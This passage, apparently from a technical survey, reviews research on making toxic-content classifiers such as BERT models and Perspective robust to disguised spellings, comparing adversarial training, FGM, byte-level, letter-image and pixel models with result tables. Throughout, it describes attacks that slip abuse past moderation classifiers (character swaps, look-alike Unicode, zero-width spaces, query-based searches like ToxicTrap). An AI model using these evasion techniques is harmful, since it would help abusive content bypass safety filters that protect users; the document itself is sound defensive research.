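FGM is limited as a defense against disguised spelling because adding r to the embeddings e doesn't change the number of tokens. Doubling a letter can turn "idiot" from one token into three, and a small shift in one embedding can't reproduce that change. FGM better models a user who replaces a word with a close synonym.

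Experiments on rumour detection support this. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, attacked BERT classifiers with DeepWordBug, a program that substitutes, inserts, deletes and swaps characters. It fooled the undefended classifier on 56.9% of the texts it altered. Training in embedding space, with a close relative of FGM, lowered this only to 56.3%, well within the variation between their 20 runs. Training on disguised texts lowered it to 50.6%, and training the classifier to give matching outputs for the clean and disguised versions of a text lowered it to 44.5%. All of these rates are high, and rumours depend less on single words than insults do. The comparison is still relevant because it uses character edits and attackers who know each defended classifier.

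### The training loop and its choices

Bespalov and colleagues describe a loop that works with one attack program or several:

1. Train the classifier on clean text.
2. Run an attack program on the training texts until the disguised copies reach a chosen fraction of the training set.
3. Repeat step 2 with each of the other programs.
4. Shuffle the originals and the copies together.
5. Train the classifier further on the mixture.

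With 10,000 training texts, five programs and a fraction of 10% for each, the mixture would contain 10,000 clean texts and 5,000 disguised ones.

The loop generates its disguises once, against the classifier from step 1. By the end of step 5, the classifier has changed and may be vulnerable to different disguises. Returning to step 2 with the new classifier would follow the min-max objective more closely, but a search queries the classifier dozens of times for each text. Random disguises need no queries, so a developer can generate new ones for every pass through the data with little computation.

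The program must also select which words to alter. Emmery, Kádár and colleagues (2022), in *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*, assumed that a bully cannot query the platform's classifier. They trained a separate, simpler classifier on posts from another site. They then deleted each word of a bullying post in turn and chose the words whose deletion lowered this classifier's bullying score the most, usually one to three per post. They used language models to generate replacements, such as "silly" or "dumb" for "stupid", and kept the altered posts whether or not they fooled any classifier.

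These changes affect vocabulary, not spelling. The study's only character edits come from a baseline called Easy Data Augmentation, which the paper describes as replacing synonyms and randomly inserting, swapping and deleting characters.

Emmery and colleagues made up to five altered copies of each bullying post and none of the harmless posts. This raised the number of bullying posts in the training data from 4,789 to 28,148, while the number of harmless posts stayed at 72,243, so the share of bullying posts rose from 6% to 28%. A classifier trained on a larger share of bullying posts tends to flag more posts of every kind, even if it learns nothing about disguises. Adding altered copies of the harmless posts at the same rate would have kept the original proportions.

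The order of training mattered too. The researchers first trained BERT on the original posts for ten passes and then on the mixture for two. When they used the mixture from the start, augmentation did not help any model they tried.

Emmery and colleagues found that the substitutions significantly reduced detection of bullying. Training on altered copies made the classifiers robust to further substitutions but slightly reduced their overall performance. Easy Data Augmentation and posts generated by the language model GPT-2 were less effective. The study is useful evidence about attackers who can't query the classifier, but it does not show that the same training would help with disguised spellings such as "stoopid".

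### Results against an attacker who searches

Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon Web Services included spelling changes in their attack, ToxicTrap. It ranks the words of a toxic comment by their influence on the classifier's score, then alters them one at a time until the classifier labels the comment harmless. Four of its five alterations change the spelling: inserting a character, deleting one, swapping two adjacent ones and substituting a look-alike. The fifth replaces the word with a synonym.

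The experiments covered three classifiers: one that separates toxic from harmless Jigsaw comments, one that assigns several labels to the same comments, and one that sorts tweets into harmless, offensive and hateful. Attack success is the share of correctly flagged comments that ToxicTrap then got past the classifier. The F1 scores are averages over the classes, not scores for the toxic class alone.

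| Classifier | Training | Attack success (%) | Clean AUC | Clean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, two classes | Ordinary | 99.3 | 0.971 | 0.823 |
| Jigsaw, two classes | With ToxicTrap examples | 60.3 | 0.971 | 0.823 |
| Jigsaw, several labels | Ordinary | 98.8 | 0.984 | 0.587 |
| Jigsaw, several labels | With ToxicTrap examples | 71.7 | 0.984 | 0.594 |
| Tweets | Ordinary | 72.2 | 0.935 | 0.730 |
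| Tweets | With ToxicTrap examples | 11.2 | 0.938 | 0.738 |
| Tweets | With examples from five other attacks | 6.1 | 0.932 | 0.685 |

Training on one attack lowered its success in all three tasks, with no loss of F1 on clean text. The improvement looks smaller when measured by recall. Before adversarial training, the two-class Jigsaw classifier flagged 59.8% of toxic comments when they were clean and less than 1% when they were attacked. The paper does not give recall on clean text after adversarial training, but its averages imply a figure a little above 60%. Since 60.3% of attacks on the retrained classifier succeeded, its recall under attack would be about 25%, and a determined attacker could still get roughly three quarters of toxic comments through.

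However, such an attacker needed an average of 104 queries per comment, up from 48, and had to alter an average of 13.0% of the words, up from 6.8%. This matters for users who retry by hand, because few would make a hundred attempts.

The tweet classifier's much better results may be partly due to its training data. About 83% of its training tweets are offensive or hateful, so flagging a tweet with unfamiliar words is usually right. In Jigsaw, about 5% of the training comments are toxic, so labeling a comment with unfamiliar words as harmless is the safer guess.

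The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of disguised spelling. With synonyms alone, the attack succeeded on 96.8% of comments against the two-class classifier, compared with 99.3% for the full version, which also edits characters. The researchers did not test the character edits alone, before or after adversarial training. Defending against some of those edits would not require adversarial training. In one printed example, the attack replaces a "t" with a monospace Unicode "t", which NFKC normalisation turns back into a plain letter.

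### Augmentation and FGM on the same data

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) compared augmentation with FGM on two datasets, using BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with nearly the same design. One dataset contains Jigsaw comments, of which 7.9% are toxic. The other is ToxiGen, a set of statements that a language model wrote about minority groups, about half of them toxic.

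Their attack shifts a text's embeddings in the direction that increases the loss, then replaces them with the nearest real tokens, so it changes words rather than spelling. In one example it replaces "observations" with "terms" and leaves the insult later in the sentence untouched. FGM makes a similar shift during training, so it should do better against this attack than against misspellings.

For augmentation, the researchers used three clean texts for every attacked one. They also tried switching off two of the network's attention heads without retraining. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean text, then on attacked text.

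| Classifier | No defence | FGM | Augmentation | Two heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 / 0.0 | 95.0 / 42.7 | 88.7 / 65.8 | 94.7 / 66.0 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 / 0.0 | 94.9 / 69.0 | 83.6 / 59.1 | 93.9 / 73.1 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 / 0.2 | 83.2 / 35.0 | 82.9 / 45.3 | 81.4 / 29.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 / 0.0 | 86.9 / 38.7 | 86.5 / 58.9 | 85.5 / 29.8 |

On Jigsaw, augmentation lowered BERT's clean accuracy by 6.1 points and RoBERTa's by 10.9. FGM did not lower clean accuracy for either model. It recovered less accuracy on disguised text than augmentation did for BERT, but more for RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, augmentation recovered the most for both models and did not lower clean accuracy.

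The zeros in the first column probably cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded, which a classifier gets wrong by definition. The researchers limited their analysis of attention heads to such texts. The attack succeeded on 67.9% of the 7,400 Jigsaw texts for BERT and 32.6% for RoBERTa, so neither classifier can have been wrong on all of them. If every successful attack started from a correct answer, accuracy over all 7,400 texts would be about 27% for BERT (94.9 − 67.9) and 62% for RoBERTa (94.5 − 32.6).

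This selection also makes the defences look more effective than they are. Any retrained classifier would get some of these texts right, because its errors would differ somewhat from the original's. The comparison needed a control, such as the same classifier retrained on clean text from a different random initialisation, but none of the four conditions provides one.

A second problem with the Jigsaw results is that accuracy on attacked texts is a poor measure of whether disguised insults get through. Only 583 of the 7,400 texts were toxic, but the attack on BERT succeeded on 5,026 of the 7,400. At least 4,443 of those successes, or 88%, were therefore harmless comments that the attack caused BERT to flag. A classifier that never flagged anything would score at least 88% on BERT's attacked texts and 92% on clean ones, beating augmentation on both.

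Switching off attention heads probably looks good on Jigsaw because it makes RoBERTa flag fewer texts, which is usually right when 92% of them are harmless. The researchers conclude that these heads respond selectively to toxic text. When the researchers raised the share of toxic texts to 90%, switching off the heads lowered clean accuracy by 36.9 points. ToxiGen is more balanced and gives a fairer test, but its statements are often hateful without containing an insult, and none of the attacks on them involved misspelling.

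FGM was also unstable on Jigsaw. BERT's accuracy on attacked text reached 42.7% after three passes through the training data and fell to 10.9% after the fourth. RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% to 12.4% after the second. The table above shows the best pass in each case. BERT's clean accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 94.6% over the same pass, so a developer who monitored only clean text would not have noticed the problem.

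### Nine disguises and nine existing detectors

A platform rarely knows in advance which disguises its users will invent. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when new disguises appear one after another. They built a dataset called DynEscape by disguising Jigsaw comments in nine ways, with 2,584 training, 430 validation and 1,294 test comments for each disguise.

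Six of the nine disguises change individual characters: they insert symbols, repeat letters, swap letters, drop letters, substitute look-alike characters, or mask letters with asterisks. The seventh replaces phrases with abbreviations or slang. The last two leave the insult unchanged and surround it with authoritative-sounding text or distractors.

The researchers first tested nine existing detectors, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over groups of disguises. The figures for ordinary text are calculated from the average relative drops in the paper.

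| Detector | Ordinary text | Six character disguises | Abbreviations | Added text | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 87 | 66.8 | 50.9 | 65.4 | 25.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 84 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 82.8 | 25.2 |
| ToxicBERT | 72 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 74.2 | 14.4 |
| ToxicRoBERTa | 83 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 67.5 | 34.0 |
| Detoxify, original | 89 | 60.2 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 29.8 |
| Detoxify, multilingual | 87 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 74.3 | 26.6 |
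| Detoxify, unbiased | 86 | 51.9 | 51.6 | 79.4 | 32.5 |
| Paradetox | 87 | 51.5 | 51.2 | 71.1 | 35.8 |
| DeTox | 82 | 59.2 | 50.2 | 60.3 | 28.3 |
| ContiGuard | 89 | 85.9 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 3.0 |

The relative drops in accuracy, which range from 14% to 36%, understate the damage. Many scores are close to 50%, which suggests that about half the test comments are toxic and that guessing would be right about half the time. Perspective scored 37 percentage points above chance on ordinary text but only 15 points above it on disguised text. ToxicBERT had the smallest drop mainly because it was the least accurate detector on ordinary text.

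Character disguises harmed every existing detector more than added text did, except Perspective, which both harmed about equally. The multilingual Detoxify scored 82.5% on look-alikes, while none of the other eight existing detectors exceeded 65%. The paper does not explain this gap, but it may arise because tokenisers differ in how they treat unusual Unicode characters.

ContiGuard had trained on all nine disguises and these detectors had not, so its lead over them is not a fair measure of its design. A better comparison is with a BERT classifier that also trained on disguised text. When the researchers trained BERT on a single type of disguise, it did well on that type but worse on nearly all the others, and on many it was no better than guessing.

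### Learning new disguises without forgetting old ones

A classifier can be trained further whenever a new disguise appears, but this changes the parameters it uses to recognise the old ones. In the experiment, a classifier learned the nine disguises in sequence, in four different orders. With no protection against forgetting, BERT ended with an average accuracy of 78.3% over all nine, compared with 85.9% when it was trained on all the data together.

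ContiGuard tries to close this gap in three ways. First, a large language model reads each comment and writes notes on its probable meaning and on any signs of toxicity. BERT turns the comment and the notes into two vectors, p and a, which the system combines as

v = (p + w · a) / (1 + w)

It calculates the weight w, between 0 and 1, from the differences between the two vectors. When w is 0, the classifier uses only the comment, and when w is 1, it uses both equally.

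Second, the training procedure finds elements of v that raise or lower the probability of both classes together. These elements do not help separate toxic from harmless text, so the procedure trains the classifier to give each class a probability of 50% from those elements alone. It also trains the classifier to give the right label when the signs of all the elements are reversed, which is meant to strengthen the useful ones.

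Third, the system stores some representative comments from earlier disguises and mixes them into the new training data. This is called replay. An additional penalty keeps the vectors of the stored comments close to those that the previous version of the detector produced. The total loss is

L = L_class + λ(L_more + L_less) + γ · L_align

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, L_less and L_more are the terms for weak and useful elements, and L_align is the penalty on stored comments. The numbers λ and γ set their weights.

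The researchers then removed one part at a time. The figures are average accuracy after the ninth disguise.

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ContiGuard | 86.5 |
| Without the language model's notes | 82.0 |
| Without stored comments | 84.7 |
| Without the penalty on stored comments | 84.9 |
| Without the terms for weak and useful elements | 85.7 |
| GEM, the best existing method for learning in sequence | 81.0 |
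| BERT, all nine disguises together | 85.9 |
| BERT, in sequence without protection | 78.3 |

The notes contributed most, at 4.5 points, while storing old comments contributed 1.8. The notes already added 4.1 points after the first disguise (87.2% with them, 83.1% without), when the classifier had no earlier disguise to forget. Much of ContiGuard's advantage therefore comes from having a language model interpret the comment rather than from learning in sequence.

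BERT trained on all the examples together came within 0.6 points of the full ContiGuard system, apparently without any notes. A platform that keeps all its disguised examples could get nearly the same accuracy by periodically retraining an ordinary classifier, without running a large language model on every comment. ContiGuard makes more sense where storing old comments is difficult or frequent full retraining is too expensive. Kang and colleagues also ran ContiGuard without the language model after training. That version processed about 220 comments a second and still did well on NoisyHate, a set of disguises written by people.

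### What carries over from one disguise to another

The word-piece tokeniser helps explain why the classifier fails on disguises it was not trained on. "Iiiddiott" and "id10t" share few, if any, pieces, so learning to associate the pieces of the first with toxicity teaches the classifier little about the second. The joint-training result shows that BERT can learn all nine disguises, but it needs examples of each.

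Training on some attacks does help against a new attack that combines the same kinds of edits. Bespalov and colleagues trained one tweet classifier on ToxicTrap and another on five other attacks. The second classifier resisted ToxicTrap better than the first. Between them, the five attacks included inserted, deleted and swapped characters, look-alikes and synonyms, so the training had covered each of ToxicTrap's alterations, even if the combination was new.

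Chai and colleagues found something similar in a larger system that combines five classifiers and has a language model rephrase each text. Leaving out adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on the kinds of attack used in training and by 3.6 points on one kept only for testing. The test attack alters text at several levels, and the training attacks together did the same, so this too is probably a test of new combinations.

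It is less clear whether the training helps with words that the classifier has not seen in disguise. Pruthi and colleagues found that it largely did not in film reviews. The toxicity studies here do not test this separately, because they do not reserve a set of insults that appear in disguise only at test time. Common insults probably occur in both the training and test comments of DynEscape, so a classifier that scores 86% there could do worse on a rare insult that was never disguised in its training data.

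Disguised spellings of a word have only the original word in common. Once a language model's notes include that word, such as "idiot", the classifier can apply what it learned from "iiiddiott" to "id10t". Rule-based normalisation has the same effect for the disguises it can undo. A developer who already uses such rules can therefore reserve the training examples for disguises that rules cannot undo, such as missing letters and phonetic spellings.

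### Why clean performance falls in some studies

Some of the losses on clean text probably come from wrong labels. An altered comment keeps its toxic label even if the alteration has removed the insult. One of the five attacks that Bespalov and colleagues used to train their tweet classifier turned an offensive tweet into "More curious lady Templars. That's my point." Such examples teach the classifier to flag harmless sentences. F1 on clean text fell from 0.730 to 0.685 after training on the five attacks, but not after training on ToxicTrap's examples alone, which had to pass stricter checks on meaning than some of the five. Training on the five attacks also used more altered texts, which may have contributed to the drop. Misspellings are less likely to cause wrong labels, because readers can usually still recognise the insult.

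Bespalov et al. and Emmery et al. altered only toxic texts, so in their training data an odd spelling or unusual synonym is itself a sign of toxicity. A classifier trained on this data can learn to flag anything misspelt, which improves its results on disguised insults but penalises harmless users who type badly or write in dialect. Ordinary test sets contain few comments that would expose this problem. DynEscape appears to contain disguised comments from both classes in similar numbers, so flagging every odd spelling would not help there. A developer can get the same protection by disguising harmless comments at the same rate as toxic ones.

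The measured effect on clean text also depends on the metric. For the two-class Jigsaw classifier of Bespalov and colleagues, neither AUC nor F1 changed on clean text, but average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, fell from 0.749 to 0.733. When toxic comments are rare, accuracy can stay high even if a classifier misses more insults. A large fall in accuracy on such data is therefore a serious warning. RoBERTa's accuracy after augmentation was 83.6% on data with 7.9% toxic comments, so it wrongly flagged at least 9% of harmless comments, even if it missed every toxic one. Before augmentation, it wrongly flagged at most 6%.

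Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute augmentation's different effects on Jigsaw and ToxiGen to the networks' internal structure. On Jigsaw, the networks rely heavily on a single attention head, and they argue that training on attacked text disrupts that head, whereas on ToxiGen the networks rely on many heads. The evidence is a correlation across two datasets, which also differ in who wrote the text and how much of it is toxic, so it cannot show that structure is the cause.

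FGM's results on clean text are easier to explain because it adds no altered sentences to the training data. It therefore cannot introduce a sentence whose meaning has changed, and it keeps the proportion of toxic examples the same. This also limits its use against disguised spelling, since the classifier never trains on the token sequences that a misspelt word produces.

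## Classifiers that read characters, bytes or letter shapes

Adversarial training has to cover many spellings of the same insult, because each spelling can split into different word pieces. A classifier that reads bytes, characters or images of text doesn't use word pieces, so a misspelt insult shares most of its input with the correct spelling. However, the classifier has to learn how these smaller units combine into words.

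UTF-8, the usual encoding of text on the web, uses one byte for each basic Latin letter and two to four for most other characters. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, so a list of 256 vectors, one for each value, covers every possible text. The table compares three kinds of input for disguised spellings of "idiot".

| Disguise | Bytes | Image of each character | Image of the whole comment |
|---|---|---|---|
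| idiiot | One more byte | One more image | One more "i"; later letters move right |
| idoit | Two bytes trade places | Two images trade places | Two letters trade places |
| Greek omicron for "o" | Two new bytes replace one | Almost the same image | Almost no change |
| Zero-width space in the word | Three more bytes | One more image, usually blank | No change |
| i d i o t | Four more bytes | Four more blank images | Gaps between the letters |

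Images help most with look-alike characters, while bytes preserve the letters the user did not change. Doubled, swapped or separated letters still affect characters, bytes and images, so the network has to learn those changes from examples.

### Learning which bytes belong together

Bytes make the input long. A Transformer compares every position with every other, so a sequence four times as long needs about sixteen times as many comparisons. Tay, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Charformer*, shorten the sequence with a small network that learns how to group bytes. Jigsaw and Google used this method for UTC (Unified Toxic Content Classification), the Perspective model that *A New Generation of Perspective API* describes. It works in six steps:

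1. Look up a vector for each byte, and mix it with the vectors of neighbouring bytes (a convolution).
2. Cut the text into blocks of one byte, then of two, three and four, and average the vectors in each block.
3. Calculate a score for each block with a learned linear function.
4. At each byte, convert the scores of the four blocks that contain it into weights that add up to 1.
5. Multiply the four block vectors by their weights and add them together.
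6. Average each pair of neighbouring results, which halves the length of the sequence.

If X(b, i) is the vector of the block of size b that contains byte i, and w is the learned scoring vector, steps 3 to 5 are

s(b, i) = w · X(b, i)

P(b, i) = exp(s(b, i)) / Σ exp(s(c, i)), summed over c = 1, …, 4

X̂(i) = Σ P(b, i) · X(b, i), summed over b = 1, …, 4

The second line is the softmax function. The next table shows the blocks for a comment that consists of a single word.

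| Block size | idiot | idiiot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i, d, i, o, t | i, d, i, i, o, t |
| 2 | id, io, t | id, ii, ot |
| 3 | idi, ot | idi, iot |
| 4 | idio, t | idii, ot |

In "idiot", the letter "o" belongs to the blocks "o", "io", "ot" and "idio". If their scores were, for example, 0, 1, 2 and 1, their weights would be 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20, and "ot" would contribute most to the result. The scoring vector is trained together with the rest of the network, so further training can change how the network groups the bytes of a new spelling as it spreads, whereas a word-piece vocabulary normally stays fixed.

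Blocks start at fixed positions, so one extra letter shifts the boundaries of every later block in the comment. The convolution in step 1 reduces this effect because each byte's vector contains information about its neighbours. The convolution also preserves letter order. Without it, "idio" and "idoi" would have the same average, which would help against swapped letters but make ordinary words harder to tell apart.

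Tay and colleagues compared how well Charformer, Google's word-piece model T5 and a version of T5 that reads bytes classify ordinary toxic comments. The figures are the percentages of comments each model classified correctly.

| Model | Civil Comments | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|
| T5 with word pieces | 81.2 | 91.5 |
| T5 with bytes | 82.8 | 93.2 |
| Charformer | 83.0 | 92.7 |

Both byte-level models did slightly better than the word-piece model, but the one with learned blocks did not consistently beat the one with plain bytes. The main benefit of the learned blocks was speed. Tay and colleagues take the toxicity results as a sign of robustness to unusual spelling, but nobody had deliberately disguised these comments.

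### UTC on clean and disguised comments

The researchers first trained UTC to fill in missing stretches of text, averaging about 20 bytes. Half of this text came from the web and half from a collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then trained it on 38 million labelled records, mostly in English. They compared it with a BERT model also trained on the comment collection, and with mT5, the multilingual version of T5. The table gives AUC on comments derived from Perspective's own traffic.

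| Model | Parameters (millions) | English | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom BERT | 235 | 0.982 | 0.840 |
| mT5-small | 148 | 0.969 | 0.878 |
| mT5-base | 278 | 0.973 | 0.906 |
| UTC | 102 | 0.977 | 0.910 |
| Larger UTC | 268 | 0.977 | 0.919 |

In English, the custom BERT model did better than both versions of UTC. UTC did better in other languages, such as Japanese, where it scored 0.867 and the custom BERT scored 0.649. For a platform with only English comments, these results give no reason to prefer a byte-level model on clean text.

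To test the models on disguised text, the researchers listed readable substitutes for each letter, such as "4", "@" or "/\\" for "a". Vowels could also be replaced with an asterisk or deleted. A program then made these substitutions at random in the Civil Comments test set, with each letter's chance of being replaced set to 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50%. The researchers did not train the models further.

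All the models had similar AUC on undisguised text, and AUC fell for all of them as the substitution rate rose. UTC had the highest AUC at every rate above zero, ahead of the custom BERT, mT5-small and the previous Perspective model. Comparing UTC with BERT is more informative than comparing it with mT5, because UTC and BERT were pretrained on the same collection of comments. mT5 was also fine-tuned on the labelled comments, but it was pretrained only on web text, which may have contained fewer disguised spellings.

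The disguises were heavy, though they did not include swapped letters. At a rate of 30%, a five-letter word has a 17% chance of staying intact (0.7⁵), and at 50% the chance is 3%. The program altered harmless comments as well as toxic ones, and the researchers reported AUC rather than recall, so readers cannot tell from UTC's lead how many more disguised insults a platform would catch at its usual threshold.

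The researchers also trained UTC and mT5-small on Civil Comments with 30% of the letters replaced. UTC's AUC returned to 86.0 out of 100, the same as on undisguised text. mT5-small reached 84.5, 2.1 points below its score of 86.6 on undisguised text.

This recovery may come partly from familiarity with the dataset, since the recovered scores came from models trained on Civil Comments and the models behind the undisguised scores had never trained on it. A fair baseline would be a model trained on the clean version of the same comments. *A New Generation of Perspective API* reports neither this baseline nor the models' scores on clean text after the extra training.

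UTC also did well on hate expressed with emojis, which replace words rather than letters. After training on such examples, it classified 90.0% of 3,930 short test statements correctly, compared with 86.0% for mT5-small. The researchers suggest that the learned blocks adapted to the emojis, but they did not test UTC without the blocks.

### Perspective's closure

On December 9, 2021, Jigsaw began using the larger UTC for ten new languages. English and the other existing languages stayed on earlier models, though Jigsaw planned to move them over. Outsiders could not easily track such changes because Jigsaw retrained its models without giving users version numbers or a full record of updates, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. In one case they cite, a later version labelled 49% fewer of the same prompts as toxic. Kang and colleagues' 2026 results for Perspective on disguised English comments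 may therefore come from a model other than UTC.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective on December 31, 2026, and stopped accepting requests for access or higher limits after February. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. It offers users no help in moving to another service.

To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can still compare other classifiers with those scores, but they will not be able to use Perspective to score newly disguised comments.

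### Giving similar letters similar vectors

A byte-level model can connect a Greek omicron with a Latin "o" only through training. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built the connection into the input. They drew each of the first 30,000 Unicode characters as a 24 × 24 pixel image and listed the brightness of the pixels in order, giving a vector of 576 numbers. The two letters look nearly the same, so their vectors are nearly the same.

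The researchers put these vectors into a version of ELMo, the character-based language model, and kept them fixed during training. A second version learned its character vectors from text in the usual way. To classify toxic comments, the researchers averaged ELMo's word vectors and fed the result to a small network.

Eger and colleagues tested each version on look-alikes by disguising 1,000 sentences from the Jigsaw 2018 comments. They chose replacements by their Unicode descriptions, so an "a" could become any character described as a form of small "a". They then checked whether the vector of each original sentence was closer to that of its disguised copy than to that of a random sentence.

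| Characters replaced | Vectors from letter images | Ordinary learned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 98% |
| 20% | 98% | 84% |
| 40% | 81% | 38% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 100% | 34% | 1% |

Letter images helped a great deal with heavy disguises but hardly at all with light ones. However, a sentence's average vector can stay close to the original's even when the sentence's only insult has become unrecognisable, so the test is a poor measure of recall.

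Eger and colleagues also compared four defences on toxic-comment classification: letter images, adversarial training, both together, and a simple rule that replaces every unusual character with the standard one whose image is most similar. Letter images and adversarial training worked better together than separately, but on toxic comments the rule did better than the combination. The rule also restored almost all of the lost performance when the only disguise was an accent on each altered letter.

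Eger and colleagues explain the rule's advantage over letter images alone by comparing it to translation. The rule turns disguised text into the kind of text the classifier knows, whereas letter images give the classifier slightly unfamiliar vectors. But the rule has to pick one letter, and it can pick the wrong one. In one printed example, accents lowered a comment's combined toxicity score from 3.29 to 0.11. Letter images brought it back to 1.37 and the rule to 3.57. With more varied look-alikes, letter images produced the higher score, 3.36 compared with 1.69 for the rule.

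*Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) points out that comparing images pixel by pixel can miss look-alikes that differ in size or position. A small raised "s" covers different pixels from an ordinary "s", so their vectors may have little in common. The method can also treat different letters, such as "h" and "b", as similar. When Eger and colleagues asked six people to restore disguised sentences, the participants made more mistakes with replacements chosen by pixels than with those chosen by Unicode description. But they recovered at least 93% of the text even with 80% of characters replaced.

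### Reading a picture of the comment

Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns scanned pages into text, extends the nearest-letter rule to whole words. The software draws the comment in an ordinary font, runs OCR on the picture and sends the text to the classifier. Invisible characters disappear because the font does not draw them. OCR can also convert a look-alike to a standard letter even if no table lists the look-alike, as long as the font contains it.

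OCR would reproduce "idoit" and "idiiot" unchanged, so a spelling corrector would still have to repair them. It can also add errors to clean text by confusing "rn" with "m", or a capital "I" with a lowercase "l". An OCR program that uses a dictionary may avoid some of these mistakes, but it may also "correct" slang and names.

A pixel-based language model reads an image of the text without converting it back to text. PIXEL (2023) draws a text as a long strip and cuts it into small patches. It learns language by reconstructing hidden patches, much as BERT learns by predicting hidden words. For classification, developers add a small output network and train the whole model on labelled examples.

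In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared PIXEL with BERT at classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained both models on 24,000 clean examples per task, then added simulated typing errors to the test texts. The table shows the results at the highest error rate, 40%.

| Measure | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
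| Clean accuracy lost, sentiment | 20.4% | 3.5% |
| Clean accuracy lost, inference | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Change in input length, sentiment | +29.8% | about −1% |

These losses are relative, and PIXEL is less accurate than BERT on clean text. In a related experiment with the full models, BERT classified 92.3% of clean film reviews correctly and PIXEL 85.9%. If the models started from those accuracies in the typing-error test, BERT would fall to about 73% and PIXEL to about 83%. PIXEL would then be the better choice for heavily misspelt text, but BERT would be better for the clean comments that make up most of a platform's traffic.

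PIXEL is also harder to train. On the inference task, nine of ten runs succeeded at one learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), but all ten failed at a rate one quarter higher. BERT succeeded in every run at both rates. PIXEL took a median of 21 passes through the data to reach its best result, compared with 3 for BERT. Tang and colleagues suggest that PIXEL's initial training leaves information about meaning less accessible. Slow, unreliable training would be a disadvantage for a platform that has to retrain often to keep up with new disguises.

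*Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a pixel model that generates text. On noisy film reviews, the pixel model's accuracy fell by 0.3, while an ordinary language model's fell by 0.6. That leaves the language model with an accuracy of at most 0.4, below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two equally common labels. It may often have failed to produce a valid label, so the difference may reflect more than how well each model understood the text.

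Neither study tested abusive text, where the score may depend on one disguised word. However, the simulated typing errors did not target look-alike characters, where a pixel model should help most.

### Meaning, shape and sound in Chinese

Chinese offers more ways to replace a character, because many characters look alike and many others sound alike. The character 赌, "gamble", resembles 堵, "block", and both are pronounced "du". TextShield, the Chinese system whose translation step appeared earlier, therefore gives its classifier three vectors for each character. Li and colleagues obtain them as follows:

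- The meaning vector comes from the characters that usually appear nearby.
- The shape vector comes from a 24 × 24 colour image, which a small convolutional network processes.
- The sound vector comes from the character's spelling in Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters.

The small network learns to recognise parts of a character and averages the results over the whole image, so it should be less sensitive to position than a direct comparison of pixels. Two characters with the same Pinyin spelling have the same sound vector. The classifier can either join the three vectors at the start or, as in the table, process each kind separately and join the results. Recall is for abusive posts that users had disguised by altering up to three words. Attack success is the share of correctly classified posts that a program got past the system.

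| Defence | Recall, convolutional classifier | Recall, recurrent classifier | Attack success, convolutional | Attack success, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 | 0.341 | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| Three vectors | 0.732 | 0.643 | 0.622 | 0.555 |
| Translation | 0.869 | 0.764 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| Both | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.219 | 0.238 |

Translation helped more than the three vectors did, but combining them worked better still. Adding the vectors to translation raised recall by 0.051 for the convolutional classifier and 0.117 for the recurrent one. On ordinary posts, the full system lowered the recurrent classifier's accuracy only from 0.86 to 0.85 and left the convolutional classifier's unchanged. Li and colleagues did not test shape and sound separately, so either could account for most of the gain.

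The vectors may help because translation left many disguises in place. In abusive posts, it corrected more than 60% of inserted characters but less than 20% of characters replaced by others with the same sound. A sound vector can still carry information about the original character when its replacement sounds the same. The system had more trouble when users wrote a word in Pinyin and then misspelt the Pinyin, because one Chinese character can become several Latin letters, which can be misspelt in many ways.

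The attack results come from a program that could query the complete system, including its defences, and alter up to four words per post. The defence made successful attacks much rarer, but each success against the full convolutional system still took about 63 queries, compared with about 66 against the undefended one. Li and colleagues found that the remaining successes tended to involve longer posts.

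The program used the same six kinds of disguise as TextShield's training pairs, so attacks using other kinds might succeed more often. However, these six kinds covered more than 98% of the real examples the researchers examined. In a separate test on English film reviews, run without sound vectors, the full system lowered the attack success rate against the convolutional classifier from 0.880 to 0.265. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only slightly, from 0.754 to 0.752.

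### Speed

Byte-level models are practical only if developers can offset the longer input. For UTC, the researchers measured how many training steps per second each change allowed, with inputs of 512 bytes:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| T5 with bytes | 200 | 18.3 |
| With learned blocks | 134 | 26.5 |
| Without the part that generates text (UTC) | 102 | 32.9 |
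| Larger UTC | 268 | 15.0 |

In a load test, the smaller UTC handled 1,000 requests a second on one specialised chip, with a typical delay of 45 milliseconds. At that rate, six chips could handle Perspective's peak load. The larger version, which Jigsaw deployed, took about 200 milliseconds, partly because the software waited to collect requests into batches.

Using letter images takes little extra computation, because the software can draw each character once and store its vector in a table. For 30,000 characters, the table holds about 17 million numbers. TextShield, by contrast, has to run a translation network before it classifies a text. Li and colleagues expect this to slow classification slightly, but they did not measure the effect.

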